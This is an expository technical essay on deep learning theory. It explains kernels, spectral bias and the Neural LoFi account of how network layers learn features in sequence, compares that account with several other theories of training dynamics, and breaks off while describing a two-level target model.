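# The order in which neural networks learn features: emergence from a residual spectrum

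## Features, kernels and eigenfunctions

A neural network computes its output in layers, each of which turns the list of numbers from the previous layer into a new list. Training adjusts the weights in these computations until the outputs are close to the known answers, called labels. As a result, the layers learn to compute quantities that nobody programmed, which researchers call features. In an image network, for instance, the early layers respond to edges and textures, and the later ones to parts of objects. An open question in the theory of deep learning is which features a network learns first and what determines the order.

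Neural networks often learn unevenly. The error can stay almost flat for a long stretch of training, drop steeply, then go flat again, as if the network were learning one thing at a time. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2026) proposes a theory of this, Neural LoFi, in which a layer learns features one by one, each when its correlation with the labels rises above a noise level that depends on the features it has not yet learned. To judge this theory, we need some vocabulary from linear algebra and an older, much simpler theory in which a single formula gives the order of learning.

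### Features, representations and kernels

One small example is enough for all the definitions. Let the input be a point on a circle, with angle θ, and let the inputs fall evenly around the circle. Suppose that some layer of a network computes four numbers from θ:

z(θ) = (√2 cos θ, √2 sin θ, √0.2 cos 2θ, √0.2 sin 2θ)

This list is the layer's **representation** of the input. Its first two entries are waves that rise and fall once per turn of the circle. The other two rise and fall twice per turn and have smaller amplitudes.

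A **feature** is a function of the input that the layer computes and that later layers can use. In practice it is a direction in the representation, given by four weights v, and its value is the weighted sum v·z(θ). Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, found three families of definition in the literature, based on the gradients of the output with respect to the weights, the last layer's kernel, and directions in a layer's activations, which is the kind Neural LoFi uses.

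A **kernel** is a function that measures how alike two inputs are. The kernel of a layer is the inner product of two representations, which means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up. Here that gives

K(θ, θ′) = 2 cos(θ − θ′) + 0.2 cos(2(θ − θ′))

so two neighbouring points score close to 2.2 and two opposite points score −1.8. Only the angle between the points matters.

The kernel also defines an operation on whole functions, the **integral operator** T. It replaces the value of a function f at each point by an average of f over all inputs, with the kernel as the weight:

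(Tf)(θ) = average over θ′ of K(θ, θ′) f(θ′)

Most functions change shape under this operation. An **eigenfunction** keeps its shape and only changes in size, by a factor called its **eigenvalue**, λ. The operation leaves cos θ unchanged, so the eigenvalue of cos θ is 1. It turns cos 2θ into 0.1 cos 2θ, so the eigenvalue of cos 2θ is 0.1. Their sum becomes cos θ + 0.1 cos 2θ, which has a different shape, so the sum is not an eigenfunction. The operation turns cos 3θ into zero because nothing in this representation varies three times per turn. When the inputs are evenly distributed, waves are eigenfunctions of every kernel that depends only on the angle between two points, because averaging a wave with weights that depend only on distance can change its height but not its frequency.

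The last of the definitions is the **kernel norm**, a measure of how expensive a function is to build from the representation. Write f as a sum of eigenfunctions, each scaled so that its mean square is 1, with coefficients a₁, a₂ and so on. Then

‖f‖² = a₁²/λ₁ + a₂²/λ₂ + …

The slow wave √2 cos θ has a squared norm of 1, while the faster wave √2 cos 2θ, which is equally tall, has a squared norm of 10. The faster wave has a height of only √0.2 in z(θ), so raising it to √2 takes a weight of √10, and the squared norm is the square of that weight. Functions made of large-eigenvalue patterns therefore have small norms for their size. Dandi and colleagues call them "low-degree" or "low-frequency" functions, which gives their theory its name.

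### The order that a fixed kernel imposes

Suppose now that the representation never changes, and that training adjusts only the weights that turn it into an output. The method is gradient descent, a long series of small steps, each of which lowers the squared error a little. Let r be the gap between what the network computes and the target function. In the limit of very small steps, the gap obeys

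dr/dt = −T r

where t is training time. Since T merely rescales an eigenfunction, the error along each eigenfunction shrinks on its own, without regard to the others. If aⱼ(t) is the error along eigenfunction j, then

aⱼ(t) = exp(−λⱼ t) aⱼ(0)

In the example, the slow wave has eigenvalue 1 and the faster wave has eigenvalue 0.1. At t = 3, exp(−3) ≈ 5% of the error remains along the slow wave and exp(−0.3) ≈ 74% along the faster one. The error along the faster wave falls to 5% at t = 30.

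However, the faster wave's error also starts to fall at t = 0, at a tenth of the slow wave's relative rate, and would fall in the same way if the slow wave were absent. On a logarithmic time axis, every exponential decay looks like a drop near t = 1/λ, so two eigenvalues a thousandfold apart produce two drops with a plateau between them. A staircase in a training curve plotted this way is therefore weak evidence that one feature had to be learned before another.

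Real networks adjust all their weights, but the same equation holds for a very wide network under a suitable scaling. Each weight then changes so little that a linear approximation around the starting weights describes the whole of training. In this fixed-kernel regime, or lazy training, the gradient of the output with respect to all the weights takes the place of z, and the kernel is called the neural tangent kernel. *Training Dynamics of Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Kalvankar, 2026), a master's thesis from Delft, derives the eigenvalues for inputs on a circle and a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units (units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through). The right-hand column below follows from these eigenvalues by the exponential formula.

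| Waves per turn (k) | Eigenvalue | Time until 5% of the error remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a constant) | 0.554 | 5.4 |
| 1 | 0.351 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 0.0788 | 38 |
| 3 | 0.0113 | 266 |
| 4 | 0.00856 | 350 |
| 14 | 0.00053 | 5,650 |

For large k the eigenvalue falls roughly as 1/k², so the time to learn a wave of frequency k grows roughly as k². The general tendency to learn low frequencies before high ones is called spectral bias. *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018), an early paper on this tendency, proves that the error on a target with a single frequency k can shrink at a speed of order 1/k at most. This upper bound does not predict the learning time.

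Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, predicted that the time needed to learn a pure wave grows as the square of its frequency k. They tested this by training networks on pure waves and recording how long the error took to fall to 5%. The time grew as k to the power 1.94 for both a shallow network and one with five hidden layers, and 2.11 for a ten-layer residual network. They fitted one overall constant to the measurements, but not the exponent. Their inputs all lay on a circle, so the result shows little more than that the fixed-kernel formula holds for fairly small trained networks on an easy domain.

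They also give the example of a target made of two waves, with k = 4 and k = 14. The network matched the slower wave after 50 epochs (passes through the data) and the whole target only after about 22,000. Under the k² rule, the faster wave should take about 12 times as long to learn as the slower one, but the whole target took about 440 times as long. The two times may not correspond to the same accuracy, so the example shows the order of learning but doesn't test the predicted rate.

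"Low frequencies first" is only a rule of thumb, because the eigenvalues determine the order of learning and they need not fall steadily as frequency rises. For example, if the shallow network has no bias terms, the adjustable constants added to each unit's input, then every odd frequency from 3 upwards has an eigenvalue of exactly zero. Basri and colleagues proved that such a network cannot represent these waves, and in their experiments it failed to learn them, so it could learn cos 4θ but not cos 3θ. Depth has a milder effect. *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density* (2020) reports that the eigenvalues for a network of depth ten still fall with frequency, but so slowly at the low end that frequencies 6 to 10 should take hardly longer to learn than 1 to 5.

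The operator T depends only on the kernel and on where the inputs fall, so one could compute every number in the table before collecting any labels. The labels determine aⱼ(0), the initial error along each eigenfunction, but they do not affect how fast that error shrinks. Even if the labels consist only of a wave with k = 14, the fixed kernel takes 5,650 units of time to learn it.

When the inputs are concentrated in one part of the circle, the eigenfunctions are no longer plain waves, and a network can learn finer detail where the data are dense than where they are sparse. Nobody can write down the eigenfunctions for photographs or text, so "low frequency" has to mean something like slow variation along whatever structured set the data occupy. In Kalvankar's preliminary tests on other architectures, the order was less strict. In an attention block, the component from which language models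 are built, a wave with k = 4 eventually overtook lower-frequency ones.

### When the representation changes

Once the inner weights change appreciably, so does the kernel. Its eigenfunctions and eigenvalues then change during training, so the exponential formula no longer holds. The labels also begin to affect the kernel, because the gradient that updates the inner weights depends on the error, which depends on the labels.

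In the circle example, suppose training raises the amplitude of the faint entries of z(θ) from √0.2 to √2. The eigenvalue of cos 2θ rises from 0.1 to 1, the function's squared norm falls from 10 to 1, and the network then learns this faster wave as quickly as the slow one. A network can thus make a function easier to learn because the task requires it, which a fixed kernel cannot do.

In Kalvankar's experiments on the circle, the changing kernel reinforced its initial bias toward low frequencies rather than overturning the order of learning. Narrow networks departed from the fixed-kernel prediction and reached a lower error by strengthening the lowest frequencies. The eigenfunctions got no closer to pure waves.

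Other targets give a very different result. Göring and colleagues compared trained networks with their own fixed tangent kernels as the amount of training data increased. On "staircase" functions, where each term builds on the variables of the previous term (such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃), the two performed alike up to roughly 1,000 examples. Beyond that, the network's error was orders of magnitude lower than the kernel's. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, a wide residual network and its kernel performed alike until about 10,000 examples.

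A large change in the kernel does not prove that the network has found useful features. In the same paper, the tangent kernel of a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 changed about as much with randomly shuffled labels, which left only noise to learn, as with the true labels. On the staircase functions, true and shuffled labels did give different results from around 3,000 examples, but rescaling the network's output removed this difference while hardly changing the error on new data. So measuring how far a representation has moved does not show which features it contains, and anyone who claims that a network acquired a particular feature at a particular point has to identify the feature.

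### A signal in a noisy matrix

The eigenvalues so far came from exact averages over all possible inputs. A finite sample adds noise, which has its own eigenvalues.

If N random numbers are independent and each has variance 1, their true covariance matrix, which records how they vary together, has the same variance in every direction, so all its eigenvalues equal 1. A covariance matrix computed from M samples of these numbers has eigenvalues that spread out around 1. When M = 4N and both are large, they fill the range from 0.25 to 2.25. This continuous spread, called the bulk, is due entirely to sampling error.

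Now hide a signal in the data by giving one direction a larger true variance, ℓ. One might expect the largest sample eigenvalue to creep upwards as ℓ grows. It does not. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, proved that it stays at the edge of the bulk, exactly where noise alone would put it, until ℓ exceeds a critical value:

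ℓ > 1 + √(N/M)

When the signal strength exceeds a critical value, one eigenvalue detaches from the bulk as a spike. When M = 4N, the critical value is 1.5. A signal of strength 1.4 then leaves the top eigenvalue at 2.25, the same as with no signal, while a signal of strength 2 produces a spike at 2.5.

Solving the condition for the number of samples shows that a signal of known strength becomes visible when M > N/(ℓ − 1)². A direction with an excess variance of 0.5 needs more than 4N samples, and one with an excess of 0.25 needs more than 16N, because halving the excess quadruples the requirement. Although both signals are in the data from the start, they become visible one after the other as the sample grows, each at a fairly definite sample size. Neural LoFi borrows this kind of staging.

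The theorem's threshold is sharp only in the limit of infinitely large matrices, and in a finite matrix it becomes a narrow zone. Baik and colleagues proved the theorem for complex-valued Gaussian data and only conjectured that the same critical value holds for real-valued data. *Limits of spiked random matrices I* (Bloemendal and Virág, 2010) later proved the conjecture for a single spike. The theorem also concerns covariance matrices, which don't involve labels, whereas the matrix in Neural LoFi weights every sample by its label. Dandi and colleagues therefore describe the emergence of a feature as "akin to" this transition and derive their own noise level by a separate argument.

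### Two meanings of "residual", three kinds of order

The word "residual" has a different meaning in each theory. In the fixed-kernel theory, it means the network's output minus the target, r, which we call the **residual error**. If the target is 3 cos θ + cos 2θ and the network has fitted only the slow wave, 3 cos θ, the residual error is −cos 2θ. It is a single function that depends on the labels, and training drives it towards zero.

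A layer's **residual space** is the set of candidate features left after removing those the layer has already picked up. Suppose the layer in the circle example has picked up √2 cos θ. Its residual space then contains every weighted sum of the other three entries of z(θ), whose eigenvalues are 1, 0.1 and 0.1. It includes sin θ even if the labels are unrelated to sin θ.

If the feature a layer picks up is an eigenfunction, the remaining eigenvalues are the old ones with one entry removed. Usually the feature is not an eigenfunction. Suppose the layer picks up an equal mixture of the first and third entries of z(θ), a slow wave with eigenvalue 1 and a fast wave with eigenvalue 0.1. Removing that direction leaves the first entry minus the third, whose eigenvalue is the average of the two, 0.55. The residual eigenvalues are now 1, 0.55 and 0.1, and 0.55 was not in the original list. Each feature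 a layer picks up can therefore change the spectrum that the next one competes against.

"Order" needs the same care, since a feature can come first in three separate senses:

- **Order in training time**: the feature appears after fewer steps, with the data and the network held fixed. The 50 and 22,000 epochs above are of this kind.
- **Order in the amount of data**: the feature appears with a smaller training set. The spike-and-bulk transition is of this kind, and it involves no training time at all, because one computes the matrix in a single go.
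- **Order in model size**: the feature appears in a smaller network, given the same data and comparable training. Many reports of sudden gains in language models concern this sense.

A result about one of these does not carry over to another. If a training set is too small for a signal to separate from the bulk, training for more epochs on the same samples does not change the covariance matrix. A wave with a tiny eigenvalue can take thousands of epochs to learn, even when data is plentiful.

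Too little data can also make the order in training time less distinct. In Kalvankar's analysis, replacing the full circle with n random points adds about 1.5/n, on average, to the effective eigenvalue of every wave. With 100 points, this adds 0.015, which is more than the true eigenvalue for k = 3. The network learns the wave with k = 3 about 21 times as fast as the wave with k = 14 on the full circle, but only about 1.7 times as fast on 100 points. When every training step uses fresh examples, steps and data grow together, so a single training curve cannot separate their effects.

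Model size has the least support from the theory so far. Kalvankar shows that, for a fixed set of low frequencies, the starting kernel of a network with m hidden units approaches the infinite-width kernel with an error of order 1/√m. This bound does not determine the width at which any particular feature first appears.

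## Whether each feature waits for the one before it

In Neural LoFi, a layer repeatedly selects the candidate with the largest label correlation and removes it from the residual space. The label correlation is the average over the data of the label times the squared feature. All candidates have the same kernel norm, so a function that is expensive to build from the representation enters at a smaller size, which lowers its label correlation. The layer then applies random weights and a nonlinear function to the selected features, which gives the next layer its representation.

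In a network trained by gradient descent, by contrast, features can grow at the same time but at different speeds, as the two waves on the circle do under a fixed kernel, so the network need not finish one feature before it starts on the next.

To tell these cases apart, we can imagine removing the stronger feature from the task and training again. If the weaker feature appears at the same time as before, the two grew in parallel. If it appears at a different time, or never, it depended on the stronger one. Several theories of training from small initial weights predict different outcomes for this experiment.

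### How Neural LoFi follows from gradient descent

Consider one neuron with weights w, which receives the representation z from the layer below. Gradient descent on the squared error changes the weights by a small step in the direction

average over the data of (y − f) · a · σ′(w·z) · z

Here y is the label, f is the network's output, σ is the activation function (the nonlinear function the neuron applies to its weighted sum), and a is the neuron's influence on the output through the later layers.

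Dandi and colleagues simplify this expression by making the initial weights very small, and those of each later layer much smaller still. The output f is then close to zero, so the residual error is nearly the same as the label, and y can stand in for y − f. The later layers operate so close to zero that their activation functions have a constant slope, which makes a the same number for every input. Finally, since w is small, the neuron's own slope σ′(w·z) is approximately c₀ + c₁ w·z, where c₀ and c₁ are the slope and curvature of σ at zero. The step becomes

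a (c₀ u + c₁ C w)

where u is the average of y z, and C is the label-weighted operator, the average of y z zᵀ. This is their Proposition 1. No other neuron in the layer appears in the equation, so each neuron evolves on its own.

The proof assumes that the layers are trained one at a time and that the output weights are never trained. It also requires a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU. Tanh is smooth enough, but it has no curvature at zero, so c₁ = 0 and the term with C disappears. The same general idea appears in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024), which shows, without assuming any structure in the data, that a function independent of the number of neurons approximates the training of two-layer networks while the weights are small.

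Neural LoFi selects the leading eigenvectors of C as features, and each eigenvalue is the label correlation of its feature. In the equation for the step, the term with u pushes every neuron along one fixed direction. The term with C multiplies the existing components of w, so the component along an eigenvector of C with eigenvalue λ grows as exp(cλt), where c combines a and c₁. Suppose that c = 1 and that two features have eigenvalues 0.5 and 0.25. By t = 10, the stronger has grown by a factor of exp(5) ≈ 148 and the weaker by exp(2.5) ≈ 12. The weaker reaches a factor of 148 at t = 20, and it would do so at the same time if we deleted the stronger feature without changing the rest of C.

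So the features within a layer grow in parallel. We remove the earlier features only in the analysis, to describe the second eigenvector once we have the first. The training equation has no corresponding step, and a computer finds all the eigenvectors of C in a single decomposition.

The factors 148 and 12 also go far beyond what Dandi and colleagues prove. Their theorem covers a period proportional to α, the initial size of the layer's weights, during which the weights stay at that order of magnitude. The exponent cλt is then at most of order α, so with α = 0.01 and constants of order one, each direction grows by about 1%. They expect, but do not prove, that the preference for large eigenvalues persists in other training regimes.

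A separate argument in the paper's appendix does not require the extreme differences in scale between layers. In a representation with m degrees of freedom, there are about mᵏ independent polynomials of degree k. A random initial neuron does not systematically favour the ones that matter for the labels, so its typical overlap with them is of order m^(−k/2). For m = 100, this gives 0.1 for the degree-one term, which produces C, and 0.01 for the next term, which the theory drops. (The paper's error estimate at this point, 1/m², is smaller than its scaling rule implies.) The argument is a reason to expect C to matter at the start of ordinary training too, but it applies only while the weights are random, and it still uses the label in place of the residual error.

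### Real dependence between layers

The situation changes from one layer to the next, because each layer builds its operator C from the features that the layer below has kept. Take inputs x₁ to x₄, each +1 or −1 at random, and the target

y = x₁x₂ + 0.1 x₃x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄

In the first layer, C has eigenvalues of ±1 for the combinations x₁ ± x₂ and ±0.1 for x₃ ± x₄. The four-way product contributes nothing to C. If the layer keeps all four combinations, the next layer can form the products p = x₁x₂ and q = x₃x₄. The four-way product is then pq, which a second-order statistic can detect.

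If the sample is too small for the weak eigenvalues of ±0.1 to rise above the noise, the first layer discards x₃ and x₄. No later layer can then learn pq, even though pq contributes as much to the labels as x₁x₂ does. In this case the later feature does depend on the earlier one. But the hard cut-off comes from the Neural LoFi algorithm. In a network trained by gradient descent, x₃ and x₄ would remain faintly present in the first layer's random weights, so a later layer might still recover them.

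### When the network's output starts to matter

In an appendix, Dandi and colleagues also connect their theory to staged learning within a single layer. For a two-layer network with Gaussian inputs, they describe the direction of a neuron, rescaled to unit length, by the equation

dw/dt = C w − (wᵀ C w) w

They conclude that the neurons learn the eigenvectors of C one after another, from the largest eigenvalue down, with a wait of order log(d)/λ for each, where d is the number of inputs. This does not follow from the equation alone. Its only stable resting points are the top eigenvector and its negative, so every neuron ends up computing the same feature. In the example with eigenvalues 0.5 and 0.25, a neuron that starts with equal parts of both eigenvectors has about 12 times as much of the stronger one at t = 10, and the weaker part then fades towards zero. The neurons can learn a second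 feature only if something stops the first from attracting all of them.

The residual error can do this because the part of it that drives neurons towards the first feature disappears as the network fits that feature. The simplified equation lacks this effect because it uses the label in place of the error.

Even the first correction for the network's output can change the order. Including the neuron's own contribution to f changes the matrix from c₁C to c₁C − c₀²Σ, where Σ is the covariance of the representation. With c₁ = 1 and c₀² = 0.5, a direction with variance 1 and an eigenvalue of C equal to 0.5 has a growth rate of 0. A direction with variance 0.1 and eigenvalue 0.25 has a growth rate of 0.2, so the feature with the weaker label correlation comes first.

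### Plateaus without dependence: deep linear networks

The simplest theory that keeps the residual error throughout training concerns deep linear networks, which have several layers but no activation functions. These networks can compute only linear functions of their input, but their training is nonlinear because the weights of successive layers multiply each other. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2014) solved these dynamics in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*.

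The correlations between inputs and targets form a matrix, which one can split into singular modes. Each mode pairs one pattern in the input with one pattern in the output, and its singular value s measures how strongly they go together. Suppose that the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance, and that the initial weights of a two-layer network are small and already aligned with the modes. The strength u with which the network reproduces a mode then obeys

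du/dt = 2u (s − u)

The factor s − u is the residual error in that mode. The factor u is there because each layer's gradient is proportional to the other layer's weight, so a mode that is nearly absent hardly grows. From an initial strength u₀, the mode reaches half its final strength at

t = (1/2s) ln(s/u₀ − 1)

The table shows when each mode rises from 10% to 90% of its final strength, for singular values of 0.5 and 0.25.

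| Initial strength | Stronger mode (s = 0.5) | Weaker mode (s = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4.0 to 8.4 | 6.6 to 15.4 |
| 0.000001 | 10.9 to 15.3 | 20.5 to 29.3 |

The two rises overlap with the larger initial strength, but with the smaller one, the first ends well before the second begins, and the error plateaus in between. Shrinking the initial weights makes the stages more distinct because it lengthens the wait before each rise without changing how long each rise takes.

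Yet the weaker mode's equation does not contain the stronger mode, so the weaker mode would rise over exactly the same period if the stronger one were absent. The singular values set the order in which the modes are learned, and the learning is clearly staged, but no mode waits for another. As under a fixed kernel, a plateau and a sharp drop in the loss do not prove that one mode depends on another. The modes' independence relies on the special starting point, because from unaligned weights they share hidden units and interfere with each other.

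### Saddles and dormant neurons

A saddle is a point where the gradient is zero but the error falls in some directions. A network is usually at a saddle when all its weights are zero, or when a few neurons have fitted the data as well as they can and the rest are still at zero. Near a saddle, the weights grow exponentially from their initial size ε at a rate μ. They become appreciable after a time of about (1/μ) ln(1/ε), and until then the error barely changes.

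*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) presents a framework in which fully connected, convolutional and attention-based networks move from one such saddle to the next during training. At each stage, the network computes a function that needs only a few hidden units, and that number grows as training proceeds. A linear network, for example, learns solutions of increasing rank. "Simple" here means computable with few hidden units, while in Neural LoFi it means having a small kernel norm. A function can need just one neuron and still have a large kernel norm.

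For deep ReLU networks, the proof in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) covers only how gradient descent leaves the saddle at zero. In the best escape direction, the largest singular value of the weight matrix in layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times as large as any other, which is a factor of 2 at the sixteenth layer. The paper suggests, but does not prove, that further saddles follow.

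Attention is a clear case of dependence. In the model of *Focus and Dilution* (2026), two of the weight matrices quickly settle into a rank-one structure, in a time of order ln(1/ε). Meanwhile, the query and key matrices, which determine where the model attends, stay at their initial size because their gradient vanishes to leading order while the other weights are near zero. They cannot grow until the other matrices have grown, however strong the pattern they eventually learn.

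Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, describe how two-layer networks learn features in a repeating cycle. At first all neurons are dormant, meaning their weights are so small that they contribute almost nothing to the output. The residual error therefore stays constant while each dormant neuron grows and turns towards the direction in which its output correlates best with that error. Once one neuron is large enough to affect the output, the active neurons quickly adjust to reduce the error, which drops sharply. Because the residual error has changed, the remaining dormant neurons turn towards a new direction and the cycle repeats. Dormant neurons keep their growth from earlier rounds, so features may grow partly in parallel here too.

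To see why the residual error matters, let φ₁ and φ₂ be two functions with mean square 1 and a correlation of 0.6.

Suppose first that the label is φ₁. Then φ₂ has a correlation of 0.6 with the label, so a neuron that computes φ₂ grows from the start. Once the network has fitted φ₁, the residual error is zero, so the φ₂ neuron no longer receives a gradient.

Suppose instead that the label is φ₁ − 0.6φ₂. The correlation between φ₂ and the label is now 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so the network initially has no signal from which to learn φ₂. The best fit using φ₁ alone is 0.64φ₁, which leaves a residual of 0.36φ₁ − 0.6φ₂. The correlation between this residual and φ₂ is −0.384, so the network can learn φ₂, but only after it has learned φ₁.

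After selecting φ₁, Neural LoFi removes it from the candidates and leaves the label unchanged, whereas alternating gradient flows subtract the fitted part from the label and leave the candidates unchanged. The two procedures can give different results when features overlap. Removing a direction in weight space does not prevent overlap, because two perpendicular directions can still produce correlated outputs on real data. With enough samples, Neural LoFi would select a redundant feature that gradient descent may never need.

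An older experiment comes close to the redundant case. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Shah, Tamuly and colleagues trained networks on data in which one simple feature and several complex ones each predicted the label perfectly. After training, scrambling the complex features across examples left the classification score at a perfect 1.00, while scrambling the simple feature reduced it to about 0.5, which is chance. The result held across architectures, optimizers and activation functions.

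This fits the idea that the complex features lose the error signal that drives their growth once the simple one has fitted the labels. But the features could also have grown in parallel, with the complex ones growing so slowly that they were still too weak to matter when training ended. The scores also measure only the network's output, so the hidden layers may have contained complex features that the output didn't use.

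### Staircases: one feature as an ingredient of the next

Some targets make an early feature necessary in a more direct way. Consider again inputs of +1 or −1 and the staircase function

y = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

When a neuron's weights are small, w₁ receives a constant push c₀ because x₁ correlates with the label. The leading push on w₂ comes from the term x₁x₂ and equals c₁w₁, so it is close to zero until the neuron responds to x₁. The push on w₃ is proportional to w₁w₂, so it stays close to zero until both weights have grown. If the term x₁ is removed from the target, w₂ loses its early push, so by the test of the thought experiment this is true dependence, and it arises within a single layer.

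Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD Learning on Neural Networks*, use a target's **leap** to measure how closely it follows this structure. The leap is the largest number of new variables that any one term introduces, with the terms ordered to make that number as small as possible. The staircase above has a leap of 1. The function x₁ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ has a leap of 3, because its second term introduces three new variables. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that, with d input variables, training time grows as d to the power of the leap or of 2, whichever is larger, up to logarithmic factors. For d = 100, this means on the order of 10,000 steps for the staircase and 1,000,000 for the other function.

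They prove a version of the conjecture for two-layer networks learning a class of functions of Gaussian inputs, under additional technical assumptions about how stochastic gradient descent runs. Each step uses a fresh example, so features that take longer to learn also take more data.

Neural LoFi captures part of the staircase. The vector u points along x₁, and the only nonzero entries of C link x₁ with x₂, so the first layer finds both variables. The variable x₃ appears in neither u nor C, so if the layer keeps only the directions that carry signal, it discards x₃, and later layers can't restore it. Stochastic gradient descent can reach x₃ in the same layer because it computes each step from the updated weights. Dandi and colleagues say a future version with several passes would have to include staircase mechanisms, among other things.

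### What fixes the order

| Theory | What fixes the order | Kind of order | Does a later feature depend on an earlier one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural LoFi, within a layer | Eigenvalues of the label-weighted operator | Training time in the derivation; amount of data when the operator comes from a finite sample | No |
| Neural LoFi, between layers | The features that the previous layer kept | Depth, and the amount of data each layer needs | Yes |
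| Deep linear networks, aligned start | Singular values of the input–target correlations | Training time | No |
| Saddle-to-saddle dynamics | Growth rates at the current saddle | Training time | Usually, since fitting one feature changes the growth rates of others |
| Alternating gradient flows | Correlation with the residual error, plus growth so far | Training time | Yes, when features overlap |
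| Staircase and leap theory | New variables that each term requires | Training time and data together | Yes |

Neural LoFi is the only theory in the table that uses the same operator for two kinds of order, which need not coincide. Gradient descent amplifies the eigenvectors of the operator computed from the sample, whether they come from signal or noise. Suppose a true feature has eigenvalue 0.25 and sampling noise has produced a noise direction with eigenvalue 0.4. With c = 1, the noise direction has grown by a factor of about 55 at t = 10, and the true feature by about 12. More training widens this gap, while more data shrinks the noise eigenvalue.

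Whether a model learns features one at a time can also depend on how its weights are parameterized, which correlations with the labels don't capture. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) recounts an earlier analysis of linear attention, a simplified form of attention without its usual nonlinearity. If a single matrix combines the key and query weights, the model goes from having learned nothing to having learned everything in one sharp drop in the loss. If the key and query weights are separate, the model learns the same task in stages, one eigenvector at a time from the largest eigenvalue down, and there are 2ᵈ families of resting points, one for each subset of the d eigenvectors.

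The random starting weights can also matter. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) proves that, in a phase where several attention patterns compete, the dynamics converge to one pattern alone if it has the largest initial overlaps with the relevant weights. In Neural LoFi, the random start determines how each neuron mixes the selected features but does not affect their ranking.

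### Ordinary training

Few practitioners start from vanishingly small weights, though the size of the weights matters mainly in relation to the labels. In *Disentangling Rich Dynamics from Feature Learning*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) trained a four-layer network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits and divided the targets by a constant. They measured how far the last layer was from using only the few features its output needs, where 0 means it used no others. Dividing by 0.2 gave a measure of 0.049 and a test accuracy of 92.7%, while dividing by 20 gave 0.56 and 88.3%. All the networks fitted the training data perfectly. The size of the training set also affected the measure, as did batch normalization, a common way of rescaling activations during training. A network can therefore move closer to or further from the behaviour that small-weight theories describe, even if its initial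 weights stay the same. The measure does not show whether the network learned its features in sequence.

**Large steps from standard initialization.** In *How does feature learning reshape the function space?*, Lobo, Loureiro and colleagues (2026) analyse one large gradient step in a two-layer network whose weights start at the usual size. The target depends on a single direction in the input. After the step, the new kernel is approximately the old one applied to inputs stretched along that direction. This raises the eigenvalues of functions aligned with the target and mixes the leading eigenfunctions. Larger steps have a stronger effect. Neural LoFi ranks a fixed list of directions within a layer, but here the list changes in a single step. The target has only one direction, so the analysis can't show whether a second feature can be learned only after the first.

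**Joint training.** In *Early learning in large residual networks*, Narovlansky and Hanin (2026) train all layers together in a network where each layer adds a small correction to the output of the one before. They take width and depth to infinity first, then the number of examples, and finally the input dimension. In this limit the network's output starts at zero, so the residual error initially equals the label, as in Neural LoFi. After one and two steps of gradient descent, the output matches that of a fixed kernel, to the order in the learning rate that they calculate. It first differs at the third step.

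They also find that the network learns only a linear function of its input early on, because higher powers of the input are suppressed more strongly as the input dimension grows. In their experiments, the nonlinearity of the learned function fell roughly in inverse proportion to the dimension. This does not contradict Neural LoFi outright, since its second-order features take a time of order log(d)/λ to emerge, far longer than the three steps the calculation covers. But Narovlansky and Hanin conjecture that the same structure holds at every later step. If so, the second-order features that Neural LoFi relies on would be hard to find in large jointly trained networks of this kind. Dandi and colleagues' own comparison on small photographs also shows clean transitions between layers only when they train the layers one at a time.

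**Optimizers.** The growth rates above are for plain gradient descent, in which a larger gradient produces a larger step. Muon rescales each weight update so that its singular values are roughly equal. In the linear network above, an idealized version with tiny steps and no momentum raises every unfinished mode's weight in each layer at the same constant speed. The mode's strength then grows as t² and reaches its final value s at t = √s. The weaker mode finishes first, at t = 0.5, and the stronger one at t = 0.71, so the order reverses. Adam, which divides each weight's gradient by its recent size, has a similar effect when a mode corresponds to individual weights. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) is about such differences in simplicity bias between optimizers. The bias that Shah and colleagues found persisted when they changed the optimizer, but their experiments predate Muon.

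Training on the same examples again can reveal features that a first pass cannot detect. On the second pass, the residual error depends on the labels through the first update, so the gradient contains nonlinear functions of the label. For example, let x be a standard Gaussian input and y = x³ − 3x. The averages of yx and yx² are both zero, so neither a linear statistic nor the second-order statistic used by Neural LoFi detects the feature. But the average of y²x² is 42, compared with 6 for an input unrelated to y, so a method with access to y² can find the feature easily. Dandi and colleagues acknowledge that reusing data can break the limits that leap theory sets for a single pass. They leave a multi-pass version of Neural LoFi, with corrections for the residual error, to future work.

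## Models in which the order can be proved

Most of the theories in the previous section concern the order in which a network learns features as training proceeds. To prove results about the order in which features become learnable as the amount of data grows, researchers build artificial tasks. They choose the features, generate the labels from them, and work out how many examples an algorithm needs to find each one. Because they know the true features, they can also check in simulations which ones the algorithm has found.

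### A target with two levels

In *Deep Learning of Compositional Targets with Hierarchical Spectral Methods*, Tabanelli, Dandi and colleagues (2026) designed a task of this kind with some depth, which Dandi and colleagues use to test Neural LoFi. The input is a list of d independent standard Gaussian numbers, and the label is computed from it in two steps.

The first step takes all Hermite polynomials of degree k in the inputs, which are uncorrelated with each other and with every polynomial of lower degree. For k = 2, they are the products of two different inputs and the squares minus 1, which makes 5,050 polynomials when d = 100. Each hidden feature is a random weighted sum of all of them. The task has d^ε hidden features, where ε sets how fast their number grows with d. With d = 100 and ε = 1/2, there are 10.

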